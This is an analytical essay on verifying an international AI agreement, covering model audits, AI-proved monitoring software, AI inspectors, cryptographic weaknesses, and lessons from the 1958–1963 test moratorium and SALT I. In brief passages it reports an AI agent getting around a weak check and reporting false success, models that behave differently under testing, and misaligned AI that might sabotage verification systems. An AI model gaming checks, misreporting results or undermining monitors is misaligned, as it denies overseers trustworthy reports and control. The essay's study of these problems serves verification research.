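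Slower progress would help less with models that can tell when they are being tested. A model that can do this today will still be able to in two years, although evaluators will have had more time to find out how it affects the model's behaviour. The model's owner could also make it more capable without retraining it, by improving the software around it. And extra time wouldn't give inspectors access to anything a government had hidden.

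The argument also works only if something other than evaluation slows progress. If the agreement capped test scores, the parties would need reliable tests to enforce it, but the slowdown was meant to give them time to build those tests. A limit on chips or training compute would avoid this problem. MIRI's suggestion therefore gives some support to an early agreement based on compute, but much less to one that relies on model audits from the start.

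Researchers don't need to wait for an agreement to test whether more time helps them measure a model, because older models no longer change. Independent teams could take a year-old model, keep looking for ways to improve its performance, and record how much its measured abilities rise every three months. If their estimates levelled off and agreed, that would suggest that more time helps. If the teams were still discovering important new abilities after a year, a modest slowdown probably wouldn't be enough.

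Researchers could hide a known ability in a model and measure how often independent auditors find it while the developers try to make the audit fail. The results would be most relevant to a treaty if the auditors had only the access a rival state might accept. For models already in use, evaluators could publish predictions of how often each kind of failure will occur and compare them with records from real use. If models behaved much better in tests than in use, and the difference didn't shrink with more study, MIRI's hope would look much weaker.

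## Whether more capable AI helps or defeats the verifiers

Forecasts that verification needs about five years of work usually assume that people will do it at today's pace. More capable AI could do much of that work, but it could also help a cheating state defeat the verification tools once they exist.

### Proving that monitoring software works

Monitoring software has to withstand a government that can spend years looking for a mistake. Ordinary testing can't show that it will, because testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. In formal verification, an engineer writes an exact statement of what a program must do, called a specification, and then proves mathematically that the program meets it for every input. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that formal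 verification used to take years of expert effort, which made it impractical for most software.

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (packages of reusable code). They started from existing fuzz tests, which run a library on unusual inputs to see whether it crashes, and turned each test into a property to prove. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. Claude proved that 239 test programs would exit normally, without a crash or memory error, for any input under 64 megabytes. It also patched bugs it found along the way.

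These proofs cover much less than a treaty would need. They apply to programs that do one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of Linux and of a type of processor called RISC-V. Most data centres use other processors and usually run software that does many things at once. The libraries may also have other bugs. A program that never crashes can still leak a secret or give a wrong answer, so a network tap that calculated every hash incorrectly could pass this kind of check.

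Other projects have gone beyond some of these limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers one complete program on x86, a much more common type of processor. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AI agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read old messages. These properties are closer to what verifiers need, because monitoring devices also have to keep secrets and show who sent a message.

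The cost of proving software correct is already low. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates a few dollars per line of code, although the figure varies a lot. The project's proofs include some for SHA-3, a standard hash function that a network tap could use. At three dollars a line, proving a 10,000-line program correct would cost about $30,000, which is very little compared with the price of the chips the program would help monitor.

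### What people would still have to check

Proofs are particularly useful between rivals because neither side has to trust the AI that wrote them. If an American model proved that a tap's software sends out only hashes, Chinese engineers could confirm the proof with a checker they had built themselves.

The two governments would still have to agree that the specification describes the right thing. The Signal project's proof is about 6.5 million lines long and rests on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which state the security properties and describe how the processor behaves. Experts from both governments could read those 26,000 lines, but a mistake in them could make the whole proof misleading.

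Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that writing specifications and models has become the bottleneck now that AI makes proofs easy to produce. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but independent evidence supports their argument. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved correct. One component worked for only one of its possible settings, and another derived its keys incorrectly, yet both passed every check. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

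Automatic safeguards can catch some of this behaviour. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), people fix the specification in advance, and the system rejects any attempt by the AI to weaken it. These safeguards catch only the kinds of failure their designers anticipated. A treaty would add another difficulty, because a government negotiating the specification might want it to contain a gap.

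### AI inspectors

Some rules are too vague to specify mathematically. For example, no formula can determine whether a long exchange between a researcher and a model counts as forbidden AI research. People could judge individual cases, but they could not review the billions of requests a large data centre handles each day, and they would learn the prover's secrets as they read.

An AI inspector could work inside a sealed environment, read the confidential records and release only a short verdict. The parties could then erase its memory, which they can't do with a human inspector. Scher and Thiergart think an AI system that both sides trusted could check complex properties without revealing the underlying data, but only if AI technology develops favourably.

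The two states would have trouble finding an AI inspector they both trust. If each supplied its own, the two models might disagree about borderline cases, and either government could train its model to favour its own side. A shared model would avoid some of those disputes, but the state being inspected could practise on a copy until it learned what the model overlooked. Unlike a mathematical proof, a model's judgment doesn't come with steps that the other side can check.

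Even an honest AI inspector would make mistakes. If it reviewed 11,000 randomly chosen records a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would produce 11 false alarms a day, or about 4,000 a year. People could investigate that many if the prover cooperated. AI inspectors therefore seem most useful for choosing which records people should examine, at least until researchers have measured how often the inspectors fail against someone trying to fool them.

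Scher and Thiergart also suggest designing AI systems to refuse to help break international agreements. This could partly make up for the loss of human witnesses as AI takes over more research. They thought it was probably feasible for 2024 systems after a few years of work, but might be extremely difficult for more advanced ones. A government that controlled a model's training could also try to remove the behaviour.

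### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

AI that helps engineers prove software safe can also find mistakes in software that lacks such a proof. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities that its models found in 680 open-source projects. It knew of patches for 629, or about 12 percent. The share actually patched may be higher, since a project could fix a flaw without telling Anthropic, but the backlog is still large.

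Repairs could take even longer under an agreement. Both governments would have to approve any change to a sealed environment's software, and each might suspect the other's patch of introducing a new flaw. A mistake in a tap's circuits could mean replacing the tap. In the meantime, a government that had found the flaw first could keep it secret and exploit it.

Verifiers have one advantage over ordinary defenders, because a state cheating on an agreement needs to stay hidden. Better AI would make each technical layer of verification easier to attack, but the state would still have to defeat them all.

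### The December 2026 cryptography findings

Most technical monitoring systems rely on cryptographic hashes, digital signatures that show which device produced a record, and encryption that protects confidential data.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, working independently with unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws are mathematical, so better programming won't remove them. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they are moving their own systems to newer cryptography by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

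They didn't name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. Official descriptions of the danger differ. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that on 2 December the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". On the same day, the agency and two other federal bodies said jointly that they saw no immediate and widespread threat.

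The companies' statement doesn't mention AI verification. The public doesn't know which algorithms are affected, so it can't tell whether the findings weaken any proposed monitoring system. The companies say the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods, published by the US standards agency NIST, that should resist quantum computers. Engineers designing new monitoring devices can therefore use those standards to avoid the known weaknesses.

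One of NIST's post-quantum standards builds digital signatures entirely from hash functions, so the hash functions it uses are probably sound. That would help taps, although they rely on hashes in a somewhat more demanding way than those signatures do.

Older equipment is a bigger concern. Many AI chips already in use identify themselves with signatures that predate the post-quantum standards. If those signatures prove weak, a software update may not be enough, because part of the signing system is built into the chips' circuits.

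Future discoveries could also undermine the plan to record hashes from the start and examine the traffic years later, because the hashes would have to stay secure until then. Hashing each record with two unrelated functions would reduce the risk, because a cheating state would have to break both.

The secrecy also creates a political problem. The US government knows about weaknesses that Chinese officials may not, so China has reason to suspect any cryptographic tool that American engineers propose, even a sound one. The United States can't be sure that it alone knows about these weaknesses, because, as Anthropic and OpenAI point out, laboratories outside the country do such research too.

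### Verification against much more capable AI

In an appendix to their 2024 report, Scher and Thiergart consider whether highly capable AI would make verification ineffective. They note that researchers are designing verification mechanisms to withstand today's opponents. One widely used security standard describes the most dangerous attacker as comparable to about 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. If AI reached the level of human experts, a state might instead use 100,000 AI systems on a top-priority operation.

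Scher and Thiergart think many current mechanisms would probably fail against an opponent with superintelligent AI. Security features inside chips would be slow to replace, and the AI might break even post-quantum cryptography. It might also invent new ways of making advanced chips, which would let a state avoid the factories that inspectors were watching.

Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that AI could also strengthen some mechanisms. For example, automated researchers might find better ways to bring out a model's full abilities during an audit. But an AI system with goals its developers didn't intend might sabotage the verification system it was supposed to protect. For superintelligent AI, Scher and Thiergart conclude that designing robust mechanisms in advance is "likely futile".

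The cryptography findings make the general warning more credible, although the post-quantum standards have held up so far. But the appendix doesn't estimate how capable AI would have to become before each mechanism failed, and some mechanisms should last longer than others. If inspectors can see that a data centre has no power, for instance, better hacking won't make it run.

The warning also applies mainly if AI reaches that level. An agreement that kept AI below it would help keep its own verification tools effective. If countries reached an agreement after AI had become that capable, they would need new tools from the start.

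### What AI speeds up little

Baker and colleagues list 14 open problems in verification across hardware, computer science and organisation. About five are mainly software problems, such as checking whether network traffic matches a declared job. AI could help with many of the others, but much of the remaining work takes place in factories, data centres and government offices.

| Part of the work | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
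|---|---|---|
| Checking software | Writing it, proving it correct and looking for flaws | Agreement on the specification |
| Taps and sensors | Designing and testing them | Manufacture and installation |
| Security features in chips | Designing circuits and comparing them with finished chips | Chip production and replacement of old chips |
| Trusted data centres | Writing and checking their software | Construction and physical security |
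| Inspections | Choosing sites and reading records | Permission to enter and travel to sites |
| The agreement | Drafting text and comparing proposals | Negotiation and political approval |

AI may speed up the design of chips far more than their deployment. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), a specialist in formal methods describes using AI agents to go from a software application to a chip design ready for manufacture in five weeks. One expert's project may not be typical, and the five weeks didn't include making the chip. Aarne and colleagues estimate that new chips would take about four years to become widespread. Even if AI reduced the development time to nothing, security features begun in January 2027 would not be widespread until early 2031.

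Inspector access depends on political decisions, and better AI might make governments less willing to grant it. A state might fear that an inspector's AI could infer secrets from power readings or traffic patterns that used to reveal little. Negotiators would then have to settle which measurements an inspector could take and which models could analyse them.

Both sides would also need time to trust a tool that an AI designed. A proof can show that the tool's software meets its specification, but their engineers would still want to examine the physical device. They might reasonably prefer a simple design they understand to a better one that only an AI could explain.

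### Why the order matters

Suppose three of the five years of verification work were software research, and manufacture, installation and testing took the other two. If AI made the research ten times faster, the programme would take 2.3 years. Work that began in January 2027 would finish around April 2029 instead of at the start of 2032. Making the research a hundred times faster would save only about three more months.

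That would be a big improvement, but it would still miss the 2028 date that some laboratory leaders give for automated AI research. AI that could do three years of verification research in four months might also greatly speed up AI development. If it brought dangerous capabilities forward by more than it shortened the verification programme, the verification gap would grow.

The current balance may be more favourable to verifiers. AI is especially good at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as writing formal proofs. It has done much worse at inventing new training methods. Verifiers may therefore get a lot of useful work from AI before it can replace the people who develop it, but only if someone gives them the money and computing power.

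AI seems likely to narrow the part of the gap caused by unfinished software. It will probably help less with finding hidden data centres. It can help analysts search satellite images, but faster algorithmic progress would also let a cheating state use smaller sites. AI could widen the gap for installed devices if it finds flaws in them faster than the two governments can agree on repairs.

AI would help most before manufacturers mass-produce the devices. Engineers could then prove the critical software correct and adopt post-quantum cryptography while changes are still cheap.

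## Does an early agreement fail if verification comes late?

For at least some of the limits that states might want to place on AI, verification tools will probably be late. Sceptics conclude that a commit-now, verify-later agreement would fail. Their argument has four premises:

1. Reliable verification tools will arrive after dangerous capabilities do.
2. Without those tools, the parties will cheat or suspect each other of cheating.
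3. Cheating before the tools are ready can bring an irreversible advantage or a disaster.
4. The agreement will not itself close the verification gap.

Late verification makes an early agreement fail only if four conditions hold. The tools must arrive too late to catch cheating, and the parties must have a reason to cheat. Cheating must also leave a rival at a disadvantage it can't recover from, and the agreement must not slow AI enough to give engineers time to finish the tools.

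Even if every premise is true, signing might still be better than the alternatives. An agreement counts as a failure here only if it leaves its parties worse off than if they had waited for verification or made no agreement.

### Some tools are late and others are not

Some parts of verification could be ready much earlier than others. Inspectors could begin counting chips almost at once, but they may need years before they can confirm what those chips are computing. An agreement could therefore begin with limits that inspectors can already check.

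AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that human inspectors inside AI companies, with access to staff and work records, could check even detailed rules about research without any new technology. Much of the unfinished verification technology is meant to keep secrets from inspectors, but according to the article, a rival state could easily steal those secrets anyway.

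If governments accepted such inspectors, most of the delay would disappear. But the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on access for inspectors in the early 1960s. According to AI Frontiers, American and Russian inspectors later counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. Those inspections began only around the end of the 1980s, about 30 years after the two governments first discussed inspections of nuclear tests.

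A state may also refuse inspectors for reasons other than cheating. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, quote Khrushchev's later explanation that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A government that is behind in AI could refuse for the same reason. Inspectors admitted to known companies would still need another way to find hidden sites.

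Verification tools will be late for any limit that requires more access than a rival will grant, but they may be ready in time for coarser limits.

### When cheating pays

States sometimes keep promises that nobody can check, because they want the other side to keep its promises too. *Verification for International AI Governance*, however, compares an agreement without verification to the prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by cheating no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated.

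How strong the temptation is depends on what a state could gain, what it would lose if caught and how likely the other side is to catch it. In the simplest case, the threat of detection deters cheating when:

**chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating**

The penalty covers everything the state would lose by being caught, including trade, reputation and the benefits of the agreement itself. Suppose the state values the gain from cheating at 10 and the loss from the penalty at 15. The chance of detection must then exceed 10/15, or about 67 percent, to deter it. A verifier that catches 80 percent of violations is enough, because the expected penalty is 12, which is more than the gain.

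If AI then improves until the same violation is worth 100, the state gains by cheating even if detection is certain, because it expects to lose only 15. The verifier's equipment works as well as before, but it no longer deters the state. If the gain starts at 10 and doubles every year, a verifier with an 80 percent chance of detection stops deterring violations after only about three months.

If violations also become smaller and harder to see, the chance of detection falls as the gain rises.

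This calculation assumes a side that cheats keeps its whole gain even after it is caught. If the other side catches it early enough to take the whole gain away, the chance of detection only has to exceed the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty.

| Gain from cheating | Penalty | Detection needed if the cheat keeps the gain | Detection needed if the cheat loses the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
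| 10 | 15 | 67% | 40% |
| 15 | 15 | Impossible | 50% |
| 20 | 15 | Impossible | 57% |
| 100 | 15 | Impossible | 87% |

Detection can deter even a very valuable violation, but only if it comes very early. If the violator keeps 15 percent of a gain of 100, that cancels a penalty of 15, and even certain detection no longer deters the violation.

The parties could agree on heavier penalties instead. A penalty of 150 would bring the required chance of detection for a gain of 100 back to 67 percent. But a penalty deters a state only if it believes the others would impose it. The surest penalty for breaking an arms agreement is that the other side stops complying too, which matters little to a state that is already far ahead. A decisive lead in AI might also protect a state from sanctions or military threats, so the penalty could shrink as the gain grew.

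Cheating may be worth less than it appears, because a dangerous AI system could harm the state that builds it. If a violation has an 80 percent chance of bringing the state a gain of 100 and a 20 percent chance of causing it a loss of 400 through a disaster, the expected value is zero. This danger deters cheating only if the government believes in it. Leaders who worry mainly about losing the race will value the gain much more highly.

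American officials reasoned in a similar way about nuclear tests. According to Burr and Montford, their usual demand for 20 inspections a year was based on sampling 20 percent of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory. If every secret test showed up as an unidentified event and every inspection of a test site exposed the test, a single test would have had a 20 percent chance of discovery, and the chance of discovering at least one of five tests would have been 67 percent. Secretary of State Christian Herter was willing to accept an "imperfect" system because it would discourage cheating, but conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted one without gaps.

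Better knowledge can improve deterrence without more inspectors. By 1962, American scientists expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union above the size they cared most about. The United States then lowered its demand to between eight and ten inspections, enough to cover more than half of those events.

### How long an advantage would last

A secret lead in AI might not last long, since matching a capability takes much less compute than reaching it first. According to AI Frontiers, the leader's algorithms will probably also leak to its rivals.

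That is a good reason to doubt that every violation would be decisive, but it applies less well to automated AI research, where a state could use its lead to extend it. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a state that continued at full speed for six months while its rival stood still would have models with roughly three times the rival's time horizon. Nobody knows how much military or economic power that would bring, or whether the rival could catch up after discovering the violation.

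If a secret project lost control of a model, or released one that helped someone start an epidemic, the victims couldn't undo the harm by copying the technology later. For capabilities like these, a short verification gap could lead to permanent harm, whereas a state might tolerate years of imperfect compliance for a capability with mostly commercial value.

### Whether an agreement can buy the time it needs

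Most forecasts of dangerous capabilities assume that nobody restrains AI development. An effective limit would delay those capabilities, perhaps long enough for verification tools to be ready. The Center for American Progress argues that keeping AI under control now requires time more than chips, energy or money, and that the United States and China can create that time.

Suppose a dangerous capability is two years away at the present pace and the verification tools are five years away. An agreement that held progress to 40 percent of its present pace would delay the capability until the tools were ready. If the tools needed only three years, holding progress to 67 percent would be enough. But if the two governments negotiated for a year first, without starting work on the tools, the capability would be one year away and the tools still five. The agreement would then have to hold progress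 to 20 percent.

An agreement can also make verification easier. One of the two SALT I arms control agreements, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, limited offensive missiles. In it, each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and other monitoring equipment, or deliberately hide things from them (the full text is in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement*, 2021). Without an agreement, neither side would have had these duties. A ban on disguising data centres could likewise make an AI agreement easier to verify.

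The limit gives the parties time to finish the verification tools only if they obey it, and they may be unwilling to obey it until those tools let them check each other. If only one side complies in the example above, the other reaches the dangerous capability in two years, as it would have without an agreement. The side that complied has slowed its own work and still can't reliably tell what its rival is doing, so it is worse off than if the agreement had merely gained no time.

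A limit can help break this circle by slowing a state that cheats, even if it doesn't stop it. A state that has to hide its work can't use its largest data centres and may have to exclude many of its best researchers. If hiding halves its pace, it would reach the dangerous capability in four years instead of two. Verification tools that take three years to develop would then be ready a year before the capability, but tools that take five would still be a year late.

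A limit that depends entirely on promises would not reliably produce this delay, since a cheat could carry on in its existing data centres. The objection is therefore strongest for an agreement that starts with something visible enough to force cheats into hiding. Even then, the limit slows only the work it covers. If it caps the number of chips but does not restrict algorithms, a state can keep improving its algorithms and build up capability for the day the agreement ends.

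### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The nuclear powers tried restraint before verification in 1958. According to a United Nations account, the Soviet Union wanted to stop testing nuclear weapons and then agree on the details of a control system, while the Western powers wanted to settle the details first. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain roughly followed the Soviet order. They stopped testing that autumn and began negotiating how to check a permanent ban.

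Scientists from both sides had given them some reason for optimism. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the technical disputes over a comprehensive test ban treaty, describes a conference in Geneva that summer where experts recommended a worldwide network of about 170 monitoring posts. They expected the network to identify 90 percent of seismic events equivalent to an explosion of five kilotons or more, and inspectors would visit the sites of the unexplained ones. But the experts had data from only one contained underground nuclear explosion, of 1.7 kilotons.

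The day after the conference ended, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year, with extensions if the parties installed a control system and made progress on other arms control measures. All three powers rushed through a series of tests before the talks opened on 31 October.

Some of those last American tests were underground, and the data from them made detection look much harder. In January 1959, the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the proposed network would reliably identify explosions only above about 20 kilotons. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, an adviser considered the new data considerably more reliable than the data the Geneva experts had used. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, then testified that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China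 would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion.

At about the same time, Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, found a way to cheat. He calculated that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. Soviet negotiators were outraged and asked why a country that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to evade one.

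The two sides still came fairly close to an agreement. In February 1960, the United States proposed banning all tests except the smaller underground ones, and the Soviet Union accepted most of this in March, on condition that the moratorium continued for those smaller tests. They had yet to settle the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium when Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane on 1 May. Burr and Montford write that this ended the chance of a deal at that month's summit in Paris.

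On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union openly resumed nuclear testing. Richards and Zavales call the test series the most extensive the Soviet Union had ever carried out, and say the country had obviously been preparing for some time. The United States followed two weeks later with a small underground test. An American panel concluded that the Soviet Union had made its bombs lighter relative to their power and had done much of the preliminary research during the moratorium.

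#### How well the moratorium fits the argument

The moratorium partly supports the sceptics, because states committed to it before they could check each other, estimates of what they could check became more pessimistic, and it collapsed before the verification tools were ready.

But it lasted nearly three years, and it seems to have held back the side that took it seriously. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Department of Defense believed it was delaying weapons development. This is evidence that a limit without agreed verification can slow the activity it limits, at least in a country whose government enforces it.

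The test moratorium ended when the Soviet Union announced that it was resuming tests, which is not how the sceptics describe such agreements failing. The other side didn't need seismometers to find out, and better detection of explosions would not have prevented the resumption. Inspections of the test sites might have given some warning, and the United States added them to its proposals in 1962.

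Much of the bad news about detection later turned out to be wrong. By the early 1970s, the number of Soviet and Chinese earthquakes that seismologists could confuse with a five-kiloton explosion was about zero a year, not 100 to 500. The cavity method was sound in theory but very hard to carry out. The cavity for an American project to test the method with a 100-ton explosion was expected to cost $3.2 million. By 1965, the project had spent more than that without starting construction.

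A list of ways to cheat on an AI agreement can make verification look weaker than it is. For example, proposing that a state hide a data centre underground doesn't show that the state could build, power and staff one unnoticed. Negotiators need estimates of how difficult and expensive each method would be, as well as proof that it could work.

The search for a test ban also helped close the verification gap. Before 1960, American funding for basic seismology was about $0.7 million a year. An expert panel recommended improvements costing about $18 million a year, and the government provided that much. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva network. The claim that an agreement can't close its own verification gap therefore looks too strong, although the research took about ten years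 and the moratorium lasted only three.

### The limited treaty of 1963

The Limited Test Ban Treaty covered only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could already detect. It has no provisions for inspectors or a control system because the parties assumed that their own instruments would be enough.

The treaty was a great success as a public health measure. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped spreading fallout, and the treaty outlasted many crises between them. The historian Richard Rhodes, cited by the Nuclear Museum, thinks it also helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries by making tests much more expensive.

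The treaty did little to stop the superpowers from developing new weapons. Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 underground tests by six countries over the next three decades, or about one a week. Burr and Montford even argue that the treaty helped the superpowers develop their arsenals by making underground testing routine.

A limit chosen because it is easy to check may last without preventing the main danger. Whether the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty failed depends on whether it was meant to stop fallout or the arms race. An AI agreement that banned only very large training runs might raise the same question if the most worrying research moved to smaller ones.

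### SALT I and missiles with several warheads

SALT I shows that an early agreement can fail even when verification works. One part of SALT I limited missile defences. The other, the Interim Agreement, essentially froze the number of long-range missile launchers on land and at sea for five years. The official introduction calls it a "holding action" that would give the United States and the Soviet Union time to negotiate a more complete agreement.

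Limiting launchers made sense because satellites could count them. The United States had 1,054 on land, and the Soviet Union had about 1,618, including those under construction. The agreement let each side replace some old launchers with new ones on submarines, up to 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union.

But it allowed both countries to modernise their missiles, and a new technology was making the number of launchers a poor measure of destructive power. A multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV) lets one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. From above, a silo looks much the same whether its missile carries one warhead or three.

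Kieninger (2016) reports in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* that a White House official calculated in June 1972 that the 1,710 American missiles on land and at sea would carry about 5,900 warheads, compared with 3,700 on the Soviet side. National security adviser Henry Kissinger told senators that the American lead would last as long as the agreement. The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles.

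The OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, an official Pentagon history, says that the lack of limits on MIRVs and modernisation "exacerbated" the arms race. MIRVs also increased the advantage of striking first, because a few missiles could destroy many of the other side's in their silos. American officials disagreed about how serious this was, and the Air Force thought fears for its own missiles were greatly exaggerated.

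#### Why the agreement left out MIRVs

Verification was part of the reason SALT I did not limit MIRVs. According to *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), an American briefing paper, the United States wanted to limit MIRV testing and deployment, which were the easiest activities to check. The Soviet Union wanted to limit production and deployment but would not accept the on-site inspections its proposal required.

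That account makes the Americans look more willing than they were. The University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* says President Nixon and Kissinger had rejected a complete ban on testing and deployment. In an interview with the broadcaster WGBH, a participant in the talks called a ban on testing the real key to verification. Senior Soviet officials told him they believed their government would have agreed to one, but Kissinger did not let the delegation try. Nobody can be sure the officials were right.

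The time in which a test ban could have worked was also short. *SALT Treaties* notes that the start of the talks slipped from autumn 1968 to late 1969, and that the United States successfully tested MIRVs in the meantime. The Soviet Union would then have had to accept a ban that left the United States with a weapon the Soviets had not yet tested. AI could present the same problem. Training a dangerous model may be visible for months, but once the model exists, its owner can copy it onto an ordinary disk.

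SALT I limited the number of missile launchers but let each side make its launchers more powerful. This was a bigger problem than late verification, and a more accurate satellite would not have fixed it. A cap on AI chips would have the same weakness if better algorithms let each chip do more.

The launcher limits still had some value. FAS's *SALT 1* reports that the Soviet Union had been deploying about 200 land-based missiles a year. At that rate, it would have added 1,000 during the five years of the agreement, while the United States had no plans to build more. Soviet construction might have slowed anyway, so 1,000 is an upper estimate of what the freeze prevented.

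The five-year "holding action" expired in 1977 without a ratified successor. The two sides had reached a compromise on a second agreement in November 1974, but disputes within President Ford's administration kept him from seeking its ratification.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In one respect, the nuclear test ban makes early commitment look safer than it would be for AI, because the explosions seismologists had to detect didn't change. A five-kiloton explosion in a given type of rock sent out the same waves in 1970 as in 1960, so every improvement in their instruments reduced what a cheat could hide. AI violations get smaller as algorithms improve, so verifiers could build better tools every year and still fall behind.

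Nuclear tests also produce signals that cross borders, but training runs do not. No instrument in another country could detect the design work that Soviet scientists did during the moratorium, and much of what a state would want to hide in AI resembles that work.

The consequences of late verification were probably milder too. The new Soviet tests in 1961 did not overturn the nuclear balance, and Nixon later recalled that the United States had a ten-to-one superiority during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. Each side could do the other terrible damage even if it fell somewhat behind in weapon design. A state that fell behind in automated AI research might have no such protection, although this depends on how quickly a lead in research becomes a lead in military power.

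In other ways, AI looks more manageable than nuclear testing. Detecting nuclear tests meant monitoring whole continents, while AI needs chips that only a few companies can make. Unlike hydrogen bombs, AI could also help engineers build the verification tools.

Public pressure might help or hurt an early agreement. Fallout from nuclear tests turned up in milk and rain in countries that had no part in the arms race, which gave the superpowers a strong reason to stop testing in the atmosphere. A secret AI project, by contrast, might give no visible sign of danger before a serious accident. A slowdown in AI would also affect companies and customers who depend on the technology, while very few people had a commercial interest in nuclear tests.

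These are also only two cases, and both involve the same two governments. They can show that an outcome is possible and suggest how it comes about, but they can't show how likely it is for an agreement between the United States and China.

### Whether waiting would be better

A government that waits for verification does not have to rely on its rival's word, but the nuclear test ban shows how much can go wrong with waiting. By the late 1960s, seismologists had reached the standard that the United States set in 1963, but the governments did not then return to the comprehensive ban they had failed to agree on. They briefly considered one again in the late 1970s and began full negotiations only in January 1994. When Burr and Montford wrote in 2003, the United States had yet to ratify the resulting treaty. By the time good tools made a ban possible, the governments had built large underground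 testing programmes that many officials wanted to keep.

If verification tools take five years and the danger arrives in two, waiting for the tools leaves three years of danger with no agreement. Waiting can also make a limit harder to verify, as it did with multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) and would with unregistered AI chips.

Without an agreement, both states can respond freely to what they see, and neither is likely to become complacent. But they have no right to inspect each other and no promise that the other won't hide its data centres, and both have strong reasons to develop AI faster.

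Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, accepted that a test ban with few inspections carried some risk, but thought the United States would face more risk without a treaty. The flaws of an early AI agreement should likewise be weighed against what would happen without it.

As an illustration, suppose a government puts the chance of an AI disaster at 20 percent with no agreement, 5 percent if both sides keep an early agreement, and 30 percent if its rival cheats on one. Signing reduces the risk as long as the chance that the rival cheats is below 60 percent. The government could therefore sign even if it thought the rival was about as likely to cheat as to comply.

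The sceptics' four premises don't include a comparison between an agreement and open competition, so all four could be true even if an agreement were the least dangerous option. Their argument succeeds only if cheating under an agreement is considerably worse than open competition. It might be, mainly because the honest side would be less vigilant.

### False reassurance

If the parties notice that an agreement isn't working and have kept the means to respond, they lose little except time and some political credit. False reassurance is more dangerous, because people who believe the agreement is working spend less on intelligence, defences or safety research than they would have without it.

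In the example above, suppose false reassurance raises the chance of disaster from 30 to 50 percent if the rival cheats. The government should then sign only if it puts the chance of cheating below 33 percent. Even with the same rival and inspectors, an agreement that was worth signing at a 50 percent chance of cheating no longer is.

A clean inspection report can reassure a government more than it should. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival has a hidden data centre, and its inspectors would find an existing one only 10 percent of the time. If they report finding nothing, the government should lower its estimate only to about 18 percent. If they would have found it 90 percent of the time, the same report should lower the estimate to about 2 percent. A politician who hears only that inspectors found no violations can't tell these cases apart, so the inspectors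 would also have to publish their chance of missing a hidden data centre.

In 1969, before SALT I, Gerard Smith, who directed the US arms control agency, warned of a similar mistake. He said that leaving some weapons unrestricted would divert the arms race towards them, and added, "You might fool yourself that you have accomplished something." American intelligence kept watching, and by October 1972 had confirmed that the Soviet Union was developing a large new missile. The public had less information. In 1978, the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* contrasted the "euphoria" of 1972 with growing scepticism, partly because of allegations about Soviet conduct. Promising too much can also cause this loss of confidence, which can make voters doubt later agreements that are easier to verify.

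The moratorium also left the United States unprepared for the practical work of testing. Richards and Zavales report that the American weapons laboratories were not even allowed to buy cable, in case the purchase looked like a plan to resume testing. The United States managed a small underground test within two weeks of the Soviet announcement, but it did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. Kennedy chose to delay the atmospheric tests, so the lack of preparation explains only part of the wait.

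In 1963 the Joint Chiefs tried to prevent a repetition. They supported the limited test ban treaty on the condition that the United States continue testing underground, maintain its laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests and improve its ability to detect violations. These safeguards made false reassurance much less likely. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, thought they came "at a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament", because they committed the country to a vigorous weapons programme.

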